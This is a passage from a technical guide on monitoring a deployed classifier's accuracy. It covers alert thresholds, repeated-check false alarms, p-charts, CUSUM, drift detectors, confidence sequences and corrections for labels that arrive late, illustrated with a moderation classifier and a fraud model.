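2. If the second sample also has fewer than 370 right, the team opens an alert and investigates.
3. If the first sample has 350 or fewer right, the team investigates at once.
4. The alert closes when a later weekly estimate reaches 93%.

The chance that one week's traffic leads to an investigation is then 0.8% at a true accuracy of 94%, 36% at 92%, 90% at 90% and 99.6% at 88%. Compared with the lower-limit rule alone, the scheme produces less than a tenth as many false alarms at 94%, but the chance of missing a fall to 90% rises from 5% to 10%. At 94%, it uses an average of 36 extra labels a week. These figures apply to a single check, and false alarms accumulate over a year of checks.

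The drawback is that the second set of labels takes another seven days to arrive, so if accuracy on the first sample is very low, the team should investigate immediately. When the second sample arrives, the team should use it alone to estimate accuracy. The first sample's accuracy was low enough to cause a warning partly by chance, so including that sample would make the estimate too low.

The separate recovery level prevents an alert from repeatedly opening and closing. If true accuracy stays at 90% and the alert both opens and closes at an estimate of 90%, the alert will change state about every other week. Under the scheme above, it would change only two or three times a year. Monitoring software offers the same feature. In an example from Grafana's *Set the alert condition and recovery*, an alert starts when the error rate rises above 5% and ends only when it drops below 3%. Datadog's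 *Recovery thresholds* describes separate recovery levels for warnings and critical alerts.

A high recovery level also keeps some alerts open too long. An alert has an 83% chance of closing each week if the classifier's accuracy has returned to 94%, but only a 26% chance if accuracy has settled at an acceptable 92%, in which case it takes about four weeks to close on average.

The team should review all these levels when it releases a new model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends recalibrating thresholds at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes. It also recommends setting tolerances for false and missed alerts and recording how many of each occur.

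### Thresholds for slices

Overall accuracy can hide a serious failure in one slice of the data. If one language accounts for 5% of posts and the classifier's accuracy on it drops from 94% to 74%, overall accuracy falls by only one point.

A random sample of 400 contains about 20 posts in that language, too few for a weekly check. If the team raises an alert whenever the slice's estimate is below 90%, it will raise a false alert in 11.5% of weeks when accuracy is still 94%, and it will miss a fall to 80% in about a fifth of weeks. The upper-limit rule has only a 37% chance of detecting that fall. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that a common measure of input drift also raised frequent false alarms on batches smaller than about 200.

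Checking many slices makes this worse. With 30 independent slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is 79%. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the slices. An alert would then require at least eight errors in 20 labels, which would happen in only 3% of weeks for a slice whose accuracy had fallen to 80%. Dolin and colleagues suggest controlling the expected share of alerts that are false instead, which is less strict but does not make up for missing labels.

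Looking for the worst slice after the labels arrive often raises false alarms. If all 30 slices are still 94% accurate, at least one will have a measured accuracy of 80% or lower in 59% of weeks. The team can use this search to decide where to look, but it needs fresh labels from that slice before it acts.

It is better to choose perhaps five slices in advance. Good candidates are slices where errors do the most harm, where accuracy could fall without affecting other traffic, and where someone could act on an alert. A language with its own slang and reviewers meets the last two conditions, while a slice defined by the hour of posting probably meets neither.

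For each slice, the team also has to choose a drop in accuracy large enough to detect. By the NIST formula used earlier, detecting a drop from 94% to 84% takes about 84 labels, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of a miss. Dividing the 5% false-alarm chance among five slices raises this to about 115 labels per slice. A slice with 5% of the traffic collects that many in just under six weeks. A slice with 1% would take more than six months, so the team has to label more of its posts and weight the overall estimate to correct for the extra labels.

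The 90% floor may not suit every slice. If the classifier was only 88% accurate on one language at release, that slice would be on permanent alert. Alerting when accuracy falls a set amount below the slice's own baseline would reveal new problems, but the team should also set an absolute minimum so that the low starting accuracy does not become the accepted standard for that language.

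## Repeated checks and false alarms

A rule that works well for one check can raise too many false alarms over a year. Suppose the team tests accuracy every week with a rule that has a 5% chance of a false alarm per test, and accuracy stays acceptable throughout. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%, and the team should expect two or three.

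The same arithmetic applies to the single-check rules when they are repeated every week. If accuracy stays at 94%, the lower-limit rule has a 99% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. Confirming each warning with a second sample cuts the weekly chance of a false alarm to 0.8%, but the chance over a year is still 34%.

Repeated checks still make a false alarm more likely when each check tests all the labels since release instead of a fresh weekly sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated streams of results with a known average and recomputed an ordinary lower confidence bound as the sample grew to 1,000. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong in 10% of streams, as intended. But the share of streams in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

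One remedy is to apply the Bonferroni correction to the weekly checks. If the chance of a false alarm is to stay within 5% a year, each check can have only about a 0.1% chance of one. For a true accuracy of 90%, this raises the alarm threshold from 50 errors in 400 labels, under the upper-limit rule, to 61. The chance of detecting a fall to 88% in a given week then drops from 40% to about 3%.

If monitoring has no end date, the team has to divide the 5% among infinitely many checks. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried giving check number i a share proportional to 1/i², which leaves 0.001% for week 52. The resulting bounds were valid but much looser than necessary, because the correction ignores the overlap between successive samples.

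### Average run length and detection delay

The average run length (ARL) of a rule for repeated checks is the average number of checks before a false alarm when nothing has gone wrong. The rule's detection delay is the time from when accuracy becomes unacceptable to the alert. Raising the alert limit increases the ARL, so false alarms are less frequent, but it also lengthens the detection delay.

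If weekly checks are independent, a rule with a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check has an average run length (ARL) of 1/0.05 = 20 weeks before a false alarm. If the rule has a 40% chance of detecting a given fall in accuracy at each check, the average delay is 1/0.4 = 2.5 weeks, plus the seven-day wait for labels.

With an average run length of 52 weeks and independent checks, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in the first year. A team can instead limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, but *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that this often lengthens the detection delay. Such a limit can also be very strict. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which is about detecting the point where a language model starts making things up, a text of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) gives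 a detector about 120 chances to raise a false alarm, so keeping false alarms to 1% of texts requires a rate of about 0.01% per token.

A team can estimate a rule's ARL by running the rule on past labels from periods when accuracy was acceptable. Many of these periods will end before the rule raises a false alarm, and leaving them out would make the estimate too low. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) accounts for these periods with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study.

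### The p-chart

A p-chart is a control chart for the proportion of faulty items in each sample, here the weekly error rate. In the notation of NCSS's *P Charts*, a guide to statistical software, the centre line is

p̄ = Σ D_i / Σ n_i,

where D_i is the number of errors in sample i and n_i is the number of labels. The control limits are

p̄ ± 3√( p̄(1 − p̄)/n_i ).

*P Chart Formulas* (2017), from the British health service trust ELFT, gives a worked example in which 1,268 of 1,893 items over 20 days were defective. The centre line is 67.0%, and the upper limit is between 80.4% and 83.0%, depending on that day's number of items.

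For the moderation team, a centre line of 6% gives an upper limit of 9.6%, so 39 or more errors in 400 labels raise an alert. If accuracy stays at 94%, this happens in 0.22% of weeks, so the average run length (ARL) between false alarms is about 460 weeks, or nearly nine years.

The chart detects large, sudden falls quickly. If accuracy drops to 88%, it raises an alert in the first full week 93% of the time. But each week is tested separately, so ten slightly bad weeks in a row count for no more than one. The team should set the centre line using data from a good period and keep it fixed. If the team keeps recomputing the line from all weeks, a gradual increase in errors will raise the line and hide part of the change.

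### CUSUM

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. With e_t errors in week t, the team computes

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − r)

and raises an alert when S_t reaches a limit h. The reference value r is the number of errors above which a week counts as evidence of a decline. The sum never falls below zero, so a long good period can't offset later bad weeks.

The standard choice of r is halfway between the normal level and the level the chart should detect, according to lecture slides in University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026). With this choice, no other chart with the same ARL detects that shift faster on average. The team expects 24 errors a week at 94% accuracy and 32 at 92%, so it sets r at 28 to detect a fall to 92%. With h = 15, the ARL at 94% is about 520 weeks.

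Suppose true accuracy is 94% for three weeks and 92% from week 4:

| Week | Errors in 400 | Measured accuracy | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 94.8% | 0 |
| 2 | 29 | 92.8% | 1 |
| 3 | 24 | 94.0% | 0 |
| 4 | 33 | 91.8% | 5 |
| 5 | 27 | 93.2% | 4 |
| 6 | 37 | 90.8% | 13 |
| 7 | 30 | 92.5% | 15 (alert) |
| 8 | 35 | 91.2% | 22 |
| 9 | 29 | 92.8% | 23 |
| 10 | 36 | 91.0% | 31 |

The CUSUM raises an alert in week 7, while the p-chart raises none in the ten weeks because no week reaches 39 errors. The last week in which the sum was zero also gives a rough estimate of when the decline began, here just after week 3.

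These are the approximate average numbers of weeks until an alert when accuracy stays at a given level:

| True accuracy | p-chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 460 | 520 |
| 93% | 42 | 16 |
| 92% | 8.6 | 4.4 |
| 91% | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 88% | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM detects a fall in accuracy to 92% in half the time the p-chart takes, but it is no faster at detecting a fall to 90%. *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide to the statistics program JMP, recommends the CUSUM for small shifts and gradual drift.

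The team's rules allow 92%, so an alert at that level counts as a false alarm. This CUSUM is useful as an early warning but does not test whether accuracy is below the floor. The team could make alerts rare at 92% but still detect a drop to 90% by setting r at 36 and h at 20. False alarms at 92% would then be more than ten years apart on average, but the average delay in detecting the drop would rise to between five and six weeks.

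Both charts also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is 94% but true accuracy at release was 92.5%, the CUSUM in the table will raise an alert within a couple of months even if accuracy doesn't change.

### The Drift Detection Method

Machine-learning researchers have developed their own detectors for streams of labelled examples. In the Drift Detection Method, or DDM, Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, track the error rate p_i over the first i examples and its standard error

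s_i = √( p_i(1 − p_i)/i ).

The method stores the values p_min and s_min from the point where p_i + s_i was lowest. It then uses two levels:

- **Warning:** p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 2s_min. The method starts saving examples.
- **Drift:** p_i + s_i ≥ p_min + 3s_min. It trains a new model on the examples saved since the warning and starts counting again.

Gama and colleagues tested the method by comparing the final error of models trained with and without it. On one artificial dataset with sudden changes, it cut a neural network's error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On a dataset with gradual changes, the error rate fell only from 23.3% to 22.5%. On a census dataset that should contain no drift, the method never signalled any.

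DDM detects large changes quickly even after a long stable period. After 40 weeks at a 6% error rate, the moderation team has 16,000 labels and s_min is 0.19 points. If the error rate then jumps to 12%, the average over all labels reaches the drift level after rising by less than 0.4 points, which takes about three weeks.

The same narrow margin makes DDM sensitive to harmless changes. If accuracy falls to 93% and stays there, DDM will signal drift after about half a year, because it makes no allowance for acceptable drops.

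Luck can also cause false alarms early on. Suppose the first 50 labels contain one error and the next 50 contain five. The low point is p_min = 2% with s_min ≈ 2%, so the drift level is about 7.9%. After 100 labels, the error rate is the expected 6%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Their sum, 8.4%, exceeds the drift level, so the method signals drift. Gama and colleagues designed the method for a model that keeps learning, whose error rate should fall while the data are stable. A fixed network's error rate does not fall like this, so its lowest value partly reflects chance.

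### ADWIN

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids averaging over the model's whole life. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, set the length of the window according to how much the data in it appear to have changed. After each new result, the basic algorithm checks every way of splitting the window into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁. If the two averages differ by more than

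ε = √( (1/2m) ln(4n/δ) ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁,

it discards older results until no such difference remains. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), which analyses ADWIN mathematically, treats each shrinking of the window as a detection.

The team does not have to choose a window length, and the estimate adjusts after a change. But the basic formula is conservative. After 40 weeks at 94% accuracy, with δ = 5%, it needs almost six weeks of labels to detect a fall to 88% and about 16 weeks for a fall to 90%. A version that uses the measured variance of the results would need about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

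ADWIN's false-alarm bound of δ applies to each step, so it doesn't limit the number of false alarms in a year. The algorithm also detects improvements as well as declines. Because it has no fixed reference level, it may shrink its window several times during a slow decline and end up comparing one poor period with another. A team using ADWIN therefore still has to compare the current accuracy estimate with the 90% floor.

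### Confidence sequences

An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true value in 95% of samples of a size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … with a stronger property:

P( C_t contains the true value for every t ≥ 1 ) ≥ 95%.

The team can check the interval after every label and stop whenever it likes, and the chance that any of the intervals is wrong is still at most 5%.

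These intervals have to be wider. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give a formula for normally distributed results with a standard deviation of one. The interval extends

1.7 √( (ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α)) / t )

to either side of the average. With α = 5%, this is 2.1 times as wide as an ordinary interval after 400 observations and 2.2 times as wide after a million. The double logarithm grows so slowly that unlimited checking costs little more than checking for a few weeks.

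One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a proposed error rate m. The gambler starts with one unit of money. After each label, the capital is multiplied by

1 + λ(Z − m),

where Z is 1 for an error and 0 for a right decision, and λ sets the size of the bet. If the true error rate is m, the bets are fair and the expected capital stays at one. Ville's inequality, a theorem about fair games, then limits the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. If it does reach 20, the team can reject m. The lower bound on the error rate is the smallest value that the team has not yet rejected.

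To test whether the error rate exceeds 10%, for example, the gambler could use λ = 0.222. Each error then multiplies the capital by 1.2, and each right decision multiplies it by 0.978. If the true error rate is 12%, the capital typically reaches 20 after about 1,425 labels, which is three and a half weeks' supply. If the true error rate is 10% or less, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

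### A test for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to test whether the error rate has risen by more than the tolerance:

1. From the labels collected before release, compute an upper bound U on the error rate at release. It may be too low with probability at most δ_S.
2. From the labels collected in use, keep updating a lower bound L_t on the current error rate. The probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ_T.
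3. Raise an alert when L_t > U + tolerance.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. If the shift is harmless, the true error rate in use is at most the true rate at release plus the tolerance, so an alert can occur only if L_t is above the true rate in use or U is below the true rate at release. These events have probabilities of at most δ_T and δ_S respectively, so the probability that at least one occurs is at most the sum of these bounds.

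Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean images of handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits' position consistently raised an alert, although it looks the mildest to a person. They also ran tests for any change in the data, which behaved much the same under a slow harmless drift as under a slow harmful one.

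The guarantee makes the test slow to raise an alarm, especially with a relative limit. Suppose the team has 1,000 labelled samples from before release, the network got 60 of them wrong, and δ_S and δ_T are both set to 2.5%. U is then about 7.6%, so with a tolerance of four percentage points, L_t has to exceed 11.6%. If the error rate is 12% from the first day of use, collecting enough labels takes more than two years. With a fixed limit of 10%, which doesn't require an estimate of the release error rate, it takes between four and five weeks.

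Real error rates change, so there may be no single rate to bound. To keep the guarantee under drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the running risk, the average error rate since monitoring began. They use a different confidence sequence because the betting version assumes a constant error rate.

The moderation team should feed its labels into this test one at a time. If the team uses weekly averages instead, the test treats each week as a single observation between 0 and 1, and its margin after t weeks is at least ln(1/δ_T)/t. With δ_T = 5%, this minimum is 30 percentage points after ten weeks.

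### Adding an automatic judge

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to cases where labels are scarce. At each step, the monitor receives one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. A second model labels all 16, and the monitor uses prediction-powered inference to correct these automatic labels with the real one. The rest of the test is the same, with a lower bound on the running risk and an upper bound on the error rate at release.

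Like PPI++, the method tunes how much weight it gives the second model, using data from the previous 60 steps. It leaves out the current step because a weight chosen from the same data could bias the estimate. The false-alarm guarantee therefore holds no matter how bad the second model is.

Most of the experiments allowed a false-alarm probability of 25%, which is generous. Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the original test, which uses labels only:

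| Task | Error crosses the limit | Alert with the second model | Alert with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with increasing noise | Step 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
| Question answering | Step 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

The second model shortened the delay by about 20% on images and 12% on questions. A third method, which used no labels in deployment, never raised an alert on images. In a version of the image test with a different error measure, the monitored network itself produced the automatic labels, and the alert still came about 30 steps earlier than with labels only.

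Alerts came earlier when the second model was better. For question answering, they came on average at step 509 with the smallest model tested and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

A weak second model can delay the alert. When the test uses only labels, each result is between 0 and 1. When the second model is added with a weight of 1, the corrected result can be anywhere from −1 to 2, and the test has to allow for this wider range. To avoid a delay, the second model has to reduce the variance enough to make up for the wider range.

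The delays are still long. Even the faster method took 300 steps to raise an alert after the hard questions began at step 200. Part of that delay comes from measuring the average error since monitoring began.

### The weakness of an average since release

Suppose the moderation classifier runs for 40 weeks with a 6% error rate, which then rises to 12%. After w more weeks, the average error rate since release is

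(40 × 6% + w × 12%) / (40 + w).

This reaches 10% at w = 80, so the average takes more than 80 weeks to exceed the limit, even if every post has a correct label. By then the classifier has made about 3.4 million more wrong decisions than it would have at 6%. The confidence sequence's lower bound is below the average, so it takes even longer to exceed the limit.

More generally, the wait is

T × (limit − old error rate) / (new error rate − limit),

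where T is the length of the good period. If the error rate rises after four weeks instead of 40, the average reaches the limit in eight weeks. If it rises to 20% after 40 weeks, the wait is 16 weeks. The better and longer the classifier has worked, the more slowly the test reacts.

The test's guarantee still holds, but it applies to the average error since release, which matters little to a team whose classifier has just got worse. Zhang and colleagues say they target lasting degradation, and they cite other methods that track the current error rate instead. An average since release is useful if the team has to show that total harm has stayed within a set limit. To decide whether to act now, the team needs a measure that gives less weight to old results.

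### Windows and restarts

The simplest change is to test only recent labels. In the example above, the four-week average error rate exceeds 10% after three weeks at the new rate. If the team waits until a one-sided 95% lower bound on that average exceeds 10%, the alert will usually come in the fourth or fifth week.

But each window is a new test with its own chance of a false alarm. At 94% accuracy this hardly matters, because an error rate estimated from 1,600 labels will almost never be far enough above the true 6% to trigger an alarm. If accuracy is only just above 90%, each check has nearly a 5% chance of a false alarm, so false alarms become likely over a year. Alarms also come in clusters because the windows overlap and one bad week affects four averages.

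The team could also restart the Podkopaev-Ramdas test every quarter, but a 5% false-alarm chance per quarter adds up to as much as 20% a year. Each restart also discards the evidence collected so far. If the error rate rises from 6% to 12% more than about four weeks into a 13-week quarter, the quarter's average can't exceed 10% before the test starts over. The release of a new model is a better reason to restart, because the old results describe a different model.

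### Change-point tests

A change-point test checks for a decline that could have begun at any time. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a general way to build one by starting a new test at every step, keeping all the earlier ones running, and raising an alert when any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, a 1971 result by Gary Lorden guarantees that the average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is at least 1/δ.

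The e-detector described in *Classifier-Based Nonparametric Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) runs a betting process from every possible starting time and raises an alert when the largest capital reaches 1/α. CUSUM has the same structure, since S_t is the largest total of e − r over all possible starting weeks, or zero if every total is negative.

Starting new bets matters because a bet loses most of its capital in weeks when the classifier works well. At a 6% error rate, the capital in the bet described earlier typically shrinks to about a sixtieth of its value each week. After 40 such weeks, a bet that began at release would take years to recover. A bet that begins when the error rate rises to 12% starts with a full unit of capital, so the delay in detecting the rise does not depend on how long the classifier had worked well.

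The drawback is that the chance of an eventual false alarm is no longer small. With a new test each week and δ = 5%, the guaranteed average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is only 20 weeks. To guarantee five years, or 260 weeks, the capital must reach 260 instead of 20. Detecting a rise in the error rate to 12% then takes about 2,650 labels instead of 1,425, which lengthens the delay from three and a half weeks to between six and seven. Delay grows with the logarithm of the guaranteed ARL, so a much longer guarantee adds fairly little delay. At 94% accuracy, the actual ARL is far longer than the guaranteed one, because the guarantee has to hold for error rates up to 10%.

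Shekhar and Ramdas propose a test that needs no fixed limit. It builds one confidence sequence forwards from the first result and another backwards from the latest, and raises an alert when the two no longer overlap. For a classifier, the forward sequence gives an upper bound on the earlier error rate, and the backward sequence gives a lower bound on the recent error rate.

They compare this with a test that uses only the forward sequence. That test keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below α, but its delay grows roughly with the square root of the time before the change. Adding the backward sequence makes the bound on the average delay independent of that time, if there are enough early results to establish the old level. However, the false-alarm guarantee weakens to an ARL of at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, which is about 500 steps when α = 0.1%.

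The two-sided test's detection delay is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the size of the change, so a change half as large takes about four times as long to detect. In one simulated run, the average of a noisy series rose by 0.4 standard deviations at step 800, and the test raised an alert at step 1,264. As described, the version for classifiers tests for any rise in the error rate, so it needs an added tolerance to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

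The p-chart and CUSUM are a good combination for the moderation team because the p-chart responds to sudden falls in accuracy and the CUSUM to slow ones. Running both produces more false alarms than running either alone, which shortens the ARL at 94% accuracy to about 240 weeks. If the team also ran a similar pair for each of five slices, the ARL could drop to about 40 weeks, so those charts would need higher limits. A change-point test with a fixed limit of 10% makes more sense if the team has to guarantee a false-alarm rate to someone else.

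## Working with labels that arrive late

Control charts and sequential tests can react only to labels that have arrived, and on the moderation platform even the newest label is for a prediction made a week earlier. In other uses of neural networks, labels take months or years to arrive.

### Queues and outcomes

A label can be late because nobody has produced it yet, or because the answer doesn't exist yet. Reviewers could judge a post as soon as it appears, so the platform's seven-day delay comes from posts waiting in a queue. The team can shorten the wait by hiring reviewers or, for urgent posts, by moving them to the front. A lender may have to wait two years to learn whether someone will repay a two-year loan, however much it spends.

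Fraud labels come from several sources with different delays. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a real system whose operators blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. An online shop often waits longer, because its label is the chargeback, the forced return of the money to the cardholder. The cardholder first has to notice the payment and dispute it (*Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information*, 2018). The chargeback can then take several weeks or months to reach the shop (*Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features*, 2018). Card issuers set a deadline for chargebacks, which puts an upper limit on the delay (*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, 2021).

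When a label records a future outcome, the delay often depends on what that outcome is. For example, a borrower can default in the second month, but nobody can confirm full repayment until the loan ends. Delays from a labelling queue usually have little to do with the correct label.

### From the fall in accuracy to the alert

Suppose the classifier's accuracy drops overnight from 94% to 88%, and the team tests each calendar week's sample once all its labels are back. These are the average waits under two of the earlier rules:

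| Wait | p-chart | Upper confidence limit below 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Until the next sampling week starts | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
| Sampling week | 7 | 7 |
| Label delay for the week's last posts | 7 | 7 |
| Further weeks until the rule raises an alert | 0.5 | 10.5 |
| Total | 18 | 28 |

The totals are slightly too high, because an alert can also come from the week in which accuracy fell. The classifier makes 6,000 more errors a day at 88% accuracy than at 94%, so the delay adds about 108,000 errors with the p-chart and 168,000 with the upper-limit rule.

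After such a large fall in accuracy, replacing the p-chart with a better test would save at most half a day, while halving the label delay would save three and a half days. The choice of test matters much more after a small fall. If accuracy drops only to 92%, the average total time to detection is about 71 days with the p-chart and 41 with the CUSUM.

If a payment model's labels take 120 days to become final, the p-chart's total would be about 131 days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its label the "blind period" and reports that observation windows of 120 days or more are common for fraud models in payment systems.

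### Why the first labels can mislead

An online shop is testing a fraud model that flags suspicious payments without blocking any. Of 10,000 high-risk payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. The model flags 400 of these and 200 good payments, so its recall is 40% and its accuracy is 92%. Disputes arrive over 120 days. Good payments never produce a label, so the shop learns that a payment was good only because no dispute arrives.

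After 30 days, half of the disputes are in. If the shop counts only payments with a definite label, all 500 of them are frauds, and the model appears to be 40% accurate. If it treats every undisputed payment as good, measured accuracy is 93%, close to the truth. But suppose a new kind of fraud lowers recall to 10%, which cuts true accuracy to 89%. Measured accuracy after 30 days is still 93%:

| Disputes received | Measured accuracy, recall 40% | Measured accuracy, recall 10% |
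|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.6% | 95.4% |
| 50% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| 80% | 92.4% | 90.6% |
| 100% | 92.0% | 89.0% |

When the model misses a fraud that it used to catch, true accuracy falls by one decision. If the dispute has arrived, measured accuracy falls too. If it hasn't, the payment looks legitimate, so the model's failure to flag it counts as correct and measured accuracy rises. If a share u of disputes has yet to arrive, the change in measured accuracy is (1 − 2u) times the true change. At u = 50%, measured accuracy doesn't change, and at higher values it moves in the opposite direction from true accuracy.

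A queue can cause a milder form of this problem if hard cases take longer. Suppose the moderation team's reviewers return 380 of the week's 400 labels on time and pass 20 difficult posts to a specialist. The classifier was right on 363 of the 380 and on 13 of the 20. Its accuracy is 94% on the full sample but 95.5% on the posts whose labels arrive on time.

Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, simulated a stream in which positive cases took 60 steps to confirm and negative ones took five. In one run, recall measured from the available labels was 85.9%, while the true figure was 71.1%. They attribute the gap to the excess of quickly confirmed cases among the labels, but chance or a change over time is a more likely explanation. Recall is calculated only from positive cases, so a delay that depends only on the class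 makes it out of date without biasing it. In 200 runs of a related simulation, where every label eventually arrived, measured recall was on average only 0.3 points too low. Such a delay can bias accuracy, however, because accuracy is calculated from both classes.

### Grouping by prediction date

The first remedy is to group labels by the date of the prediction rather than the date the label arrived. Some of the disputes that reach the shop in June are about payments made as far back as February. If sales double in June, dividing June's disputes by June's payments makes the fraud rate appear to fall, because most of those disputes are about payments from earlier months, when sales were lower.

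The shop can then wait until a group reaches a fixed age, or maturity, before computing its accuracy. That age is 120 days for these payments and seven days for the moderation platform, or longer if specialists are still judging some posts. Waiting requires no model of the delay, but every result is at least that old, and a recent window has fewer labels. If 0.2% of posts contain violent threats, there is a 4% chance that four weeks of random samples contain none. If the last week's labels are still missing, the chance of having no labelled threats rises to 9%.

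While it waits for labels, the shop can compare groups of payments at the same age. It should track missed frauds separately, because accuracy can stay the same when they increase. In the example, when recall falls, the number of disputes about unflagged payments, counted after 30 days, rises from 300 to 450, while measured accuracy stays at 93%.

### Correcting immature groups

The shop can also use past groups to estimate how many disputes are still to come. Let F(s) be the share of all disputes that arrive within s days of payment. If D disputes have arrived by then, the estimated final number is

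D / F(s).

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they count recent infections. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* describes a table with one row for each date of illness and one column for each reporting delay. The table is called the reporting triangle because its lower right corner is empty, as those reports haven't arrived. Adding up only the reports received so far makes recent counts too low.

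For a group of 30-day-old payments after recall has fallen to 10%, the correction works like this:

1. The model flagged 300 payments. The shop has received disputes about 50 of these and about 450 unflagged ones.
2. In past groups that are now complete, half of the disputes arrived within 30 days, so F(30) = 0.5.
3. Dividing by 0.5 gives an estimated 100 frauds among the flagged payments and 900 among the rest.
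4. The model therefore made 200 wrong flags and missed 900 frauds. That is 1,100 errors, and accuracy is 89%.

If the shop knows F exactly, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.3 percentage points. After ten days, when only 20% of disputes have arrived, it would be about 0.6 percentage points.

Insurers use a step-by-step version called the chain-ladder method to estimate claims that customers haven't yet reported. If the number of disputes typically grows by a factor of 1.6 between day 30 and day 60, and by 1.25 between day 60 and day 120, the day-120 count will be about twice the day-30 count. Each factor can be estimated from every group old enough to show that step, even if the group is still incomplete. *Modeling the occurrence of events subject to a reporting delay* (2019) derives the method by treating unreported events as missing data. *Claim Reserving via Inverse Probability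 Weighting* (2023) derives it by giving each reported claim a weight of one over its chance of having been reported by now, just as a sampled post with a 1 in 500 chance of selection represents 500 posts.

The shop shouldn't estimate F from disputes about recent payments. Every dispute it has received so far about a payment made in the past 30 days has a delay of at most 30 days, so the shop would conclude that all disputes arrive within 30 days and make no correction. The insurance paper warns about this bias, which statisticians call right truncation.

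Advertisers correct individual cases instead of totals. A customer may buy something days after clicking on an advertisement, and until then the click looks like a failure. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) gives the correction as a weight for each case with features x and recorded answer y:

w = P(true answer is y | x) / P(recorded answer is y | x).

In the fraud example, a flagged payment with a dispute gets a weight of 2, and one without gets a weight of 0.8 because only 200 of the 250 undisputed flagged payments are actually good. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui et al., 2020) proved that this weighting is consistent, meaning its error shrinks to zero as data accumulate. The weighting also beat existing methods in the paper's offline and online experiments. The paper used it for training, but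 the same weights can correct a measurement of accuracy if the two probabilities are right.

### When the correction fails

All these corrections assume that labels arrive as they did in the past. Suppose a backlog at the banks lets only 35% of disputes reach the shop within 30 days. The shop then has 35 disputes about flagged payments and 315 about unflagged ones. Dividing by the old figure of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 91.4%, but the true accuracy is 89%. *Nowcasting the COVID‐19 pandemic in Bavaria* found that ignoring changes in reporting delay "can severely bias" the estimated number of cases. In that study, the delay also varied with the day of the week.

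The delay can also depend on the model's decision. If the shop emails customers about flagged payments, they will dispute those sooner, so flagged and unflagged payments need separate arrival curves. New kinds of fraud are harder to handle. Victims may take months to notice a small monthly charge, and the shop can't estimate that delay from past groups that contain no such fraud. The correction is therefore least reliable when the fraud has changed, which is when the shop most needs it.

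A team can check the arrival curve by following each group until its labels are in and comparing the final count with the earlier estimates. If the estimates start to run consistently high or consistently low, the curve is out of date. This check also has to wait for late labels, so for groups younger than about 30 days the shop would do better to report a range based on the fastest and slowest arrival curves it has seen.

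### Average confidence

Some methods estimate accuracy from the model's own outputs before any labels arrive. The simplest uses confidence, the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 90% of the decisions that it makes with 90% confidence. Neural networks are often overconfident, so the team first corrects their probabilities on labelled data. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores z by a number T:

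p_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

A value of T above 1 lowers the confidence. The team picks the T that best fits the labelled data, then averages the confidence over N new predictions:

â = (1/N) Σ max_k p_k(x_j).

If the model is calibrated on current traffic, this estimate is right on average. Prati and de Faria combine it with the labels that have arrived. Suppose 250 of the week's 400 labels are back, 237 of those predictions were right, and average confidence on the other 150 is 92%. The estimate is (237 + 0.92 × 150)/400, or 93.8%. As each remaining label arrives, it replaces the model's confidence in that prediction.

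In a test on airline data, the model's average confidence before recalibration was 72.8%, but its accuracy was 63.8%. Using its raw probabilities in place of missing labels gave an accuracy estimate 9.0 points higher than using the available labels alone. After recalibration, the difference was 1.7 points.

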